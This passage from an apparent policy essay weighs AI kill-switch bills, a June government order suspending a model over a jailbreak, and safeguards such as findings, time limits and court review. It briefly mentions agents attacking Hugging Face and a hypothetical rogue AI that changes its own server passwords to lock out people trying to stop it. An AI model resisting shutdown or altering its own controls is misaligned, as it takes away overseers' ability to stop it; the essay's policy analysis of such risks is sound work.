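A 72-hour review is much too slow for an agent that is already attacking someone. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half days, so a review that began with the first action would have lasted for two-thirds of the attack. Milder measures could also fall short or make things worse. For example, throttling an agent that is stealing passwords would slow the theft but not stop it.

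"Restrict first" is therefore good advice for limiting how many people a shutdown affects, but it can be too weak for stopping the agent. In an emergency, a company should stop the suspected agent completely, revoke its credentials and cut its network access, without interrupting service to other customers. It can restart the agent in an hour if the alarm was false. Staff should extend the stop to a whole model only if they can't isolate the agent or if the fault seems to affect every copy. Agents that keep a power grid or a hospital running need a controlled stop instead.

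### Whether companies or the government should decide

Senator Kennedy would require companies to have an off switch but let them decide when to use it. A supporter could argue that the developer knows its system best, can act fastest and has no political reason to shut it down. But a developer may also have reasons not to act. Withdrawing a popular model costs it money, and many of the people the model could hurt have no connection to the company. OpenAI's staff had full control of the ExploitGym agents on 27 June and still let them continue.

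The bill from Lieu and Representative Moran would also let the government order a stop. In statements released by Lieu's office, groups that support the bill give two main reasons. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Connor Leahy of ControlAI says the government must be able to stop AI systems that threaten national security. If Sacks's account of June is correct, a third reason is that a company may refuse to act when asked.

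Lieu's comparisons support the duty to have a shutdown switch and the government's power to order a shutdown separately. His examples of factories, subways and jet skis, which have kill switches, support the duty, but their operators normally decide when to use the switches. His examples of regulators removing contaminated food and dangerous toys from sale are closer to a government stop order. He also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring shutdown capability. This is weak evidence of support for stop orders, because voters were asked about the duty.

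How wide the mandate can safely be depends partly on who decides when to shut an agent down. A law could require a developer to be able to cancel its own agents' credentials, isolate their servers and delete their scheduled jobs. If only the developer can use these controls, the law gives the government little new power.

If the government can order their use, and can give similar orders to banks and web hosts, its power is much greater. A newspaper, for example, might use agents to pay its reporters and publish its website. An order to stop one model would be a nuisance, but the newspaper could probably switch to another. An order to its bank and web host to cancel every credential its agents hold could take the website offline and leave the reporters unpaid.

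A wide duty to be able to stop things is therefore easier to justify than an equally wide power to order them stopped. The law might let the government order a developer to suspend a dangerous agent at once, but require a judge's approval before it orders third parties to cut off a customer's bank account or website. Kennedy's approach could include a wide capability duty without any such rule, although press reports suggest the duty in his bill is narrow. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, describes Lieu and Moran's capability duty as covering models, "including any AI agents". If Congress makes that coverage more explicit in the bill, it should also decide how much of the capability the secretary may order a company to use.

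### Objections to any mandate

**Attackers could use the switch.** An attacker who gained control of a company's shutdown mechanism could stop its model for every customer. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because critics feared that it would create a single point of failure. A hospital whose appointment system used the model would suffer whether the government or an attacker shut the model down.

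But large developers already have such controls, as Anthropic showed in June. A mandate would create a new target for attackers mainly if it let officials operate the controls directly. The law can avoid this by requiring officials to send orders to the company, whose staff would confirm each one through a separate channel before acting. A company could also let any employee on duty stop one agent but require two senior people to stop a whole model. That would slow an attacker without making everyday stops difficult.

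The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The essay treats this scenario as science fiction and a poor guide to policy. The scenario still illustrates well why an agent must not be able to alter the controls that stop it, because a switch that relied on those passwords would fail when people needed it.

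**Shutdowns disrupt services that depend on the model.** Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued over the June order and told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. According to CEPA, a policy research organisation, the order also hurt people using the models to defend computer systems. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted by ITPro, expects smaller companies to be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

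The June order may even have been a mild example, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Businesses would have had to move far more work if the government had stopped a model they had used for two years.

The usual remedy is a fallback, and stopping only one agent or account avoids most of the problem. Without a mandate, services would still fail when a developer had to withdraw a model, and their operators would have had less reason to prepare. Gary Barlet of Illumio tells ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if someone used it too aggressively or without clear standards, but that clear requirements would make businesses more willing to invest in AI. Both claims are plausible, and together they suggest that much of the harm would come from unpredictability. Barlet and Guccione both work for companies that sell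 security products, so they have some interest in new security requirements.

**The legal minimum could become the standard.** Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns in Reason that companies might do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety. This risk is real, but the current standard is so low that a legal minimum would be an improvement for most of the organisations in the Kiteworks survey. Customers could still demand more in their contracts.

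Thierer's warning applies most strongly to a badly chosen minimum, such as a duty that requires only a way to stop inference. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying results and letting companies compete on how to achieve them.

Thierer also fears that American companies would fall behind foreign rivals, because American law doesn't govern Chinese AI systems. He compares AI with drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States. Requiring companies to be able to stop a system is a much lighter burden than making them get permission before selling it, though Bhargava says the ability to stop it would still be costly to build. Sudden orders to stop systems may drive away more customers than the requirement itself. Rasser argues that each unpredictable loss of access pushes foreign businesses and governments towards Chinese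 models, which are often cheaper.

**Officials could abuse the power.** Thierer calls a government kill switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and thinks it could threaten free speech. The June order gives grounds for this worry. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the Pentagon used its models. When the order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. In October, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, favoured using export controls to discipline AI companies.

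None of this proves that the order was retaliation. Rasser says his case for reform doesn't depend on whether it was, since even valid evidence needs a proper process. But a company that had criticised the government would have good reason to worry about future orders.

Opponents of a mandate cite the government's action in June as a warning. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the US government now has a kill switch for American AI companies "every time a vulnerability surfaces". But the government acted without a kill-switch law, so defeating the bills in Congress would leave it with the same power. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such decisions can start to function as a rule before anyone has written one. People who fear abuse therefore have a reason to support a law that limits the government's shutdown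 power and bars it from ordering shutdowns by other means.

### Safeguards

The June order had few of the safeguards that its critics want. The table compares it with the two House bills and Rasser's proposal.

| Safeguard | June order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the concern | The secretary must determine that an incident has occurred | Written finding for a final order | Independent validation, and a written determination within 30 days |
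| Time limits | None made public | A company's request for reconsideration fails if the secretary doesn't answer in five days | 45 days for a provisional order, then up to 90 days at a time | The order lapses if the government misses a deadline |
| Proportionality | Covered every foreign person | Required | The secretary can limit an order to certain people or uses | A ladder of measures |
| Court review | A customer sued after 11 days | A company can petition within 60 days | Only on constitutional grounds until there is a final order | Required |

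The time limits in the FRONTIER Act (45 days) and Rasser's proposal (30 days) would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. Such limits mainly protect companies from orders that officials forget or prefer not to review. If the government does not respond by the deadline, the order ends under Rasser's proposal, but under the AI Kill Switch Act the company's request for reconsideration is denied. Rasser's rule therefore gives officials a stronger reason to examine the evidence.

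Proportionality would probably have made the most difference in June. The government could have told Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report, or to suspend security-related requests until it had done so. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June shows that officials could distinguish between users.

Someone has to establish the facts before anyone can judge whether a shutdown order is proportionate. A written finding would have had to include an explanation of what Fable 5 could do that other models couldn't. An honest explanation might have ended the order within days, or shown that Sacks was right. A company can also challenge a specific finding in court much more easily than a general reference to national security.

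Court review is necessary but often slow, and American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A court that heard a challenge after two months could not have prevented any of June's disruption. Congress could require a judge to hear an urgent challenge within a few days and keep the order in force until then. An agent that was attacking a hospital would rightly stay shut down until the hearing. In a dispute over a jailbreak, a few days offline would be disruptive but much better than 18 days.

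The AI Kill Switch Act might not have authorised the June order, because a jailbreak that researchers found and that had caused no known harm doesn't fit easily into any of the bill's four kinds of incident. That weakens the claim by Lieu's office that the bill addresses models with insufficient guardrails. It also means the bill's safeguards would not have helped Anthropic if Commerce could still use export law. The FRONTIER Act would bar the use of export law for catastrophic risks. It would also require officials to consider whether the help a model provides is already publicly available, which would have made Anthropic's comparison with other models central to the case.

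Some evidence in such cases will be secret, because describing a jailbreak in detail can help people use it. Rasser would require the agency to publish unclassified findings, and Congress could let a judge and an independent technical expert see the rest. Otherwise, customers who lose a service will have to decide whether to believe the government or the company, as they did in June.
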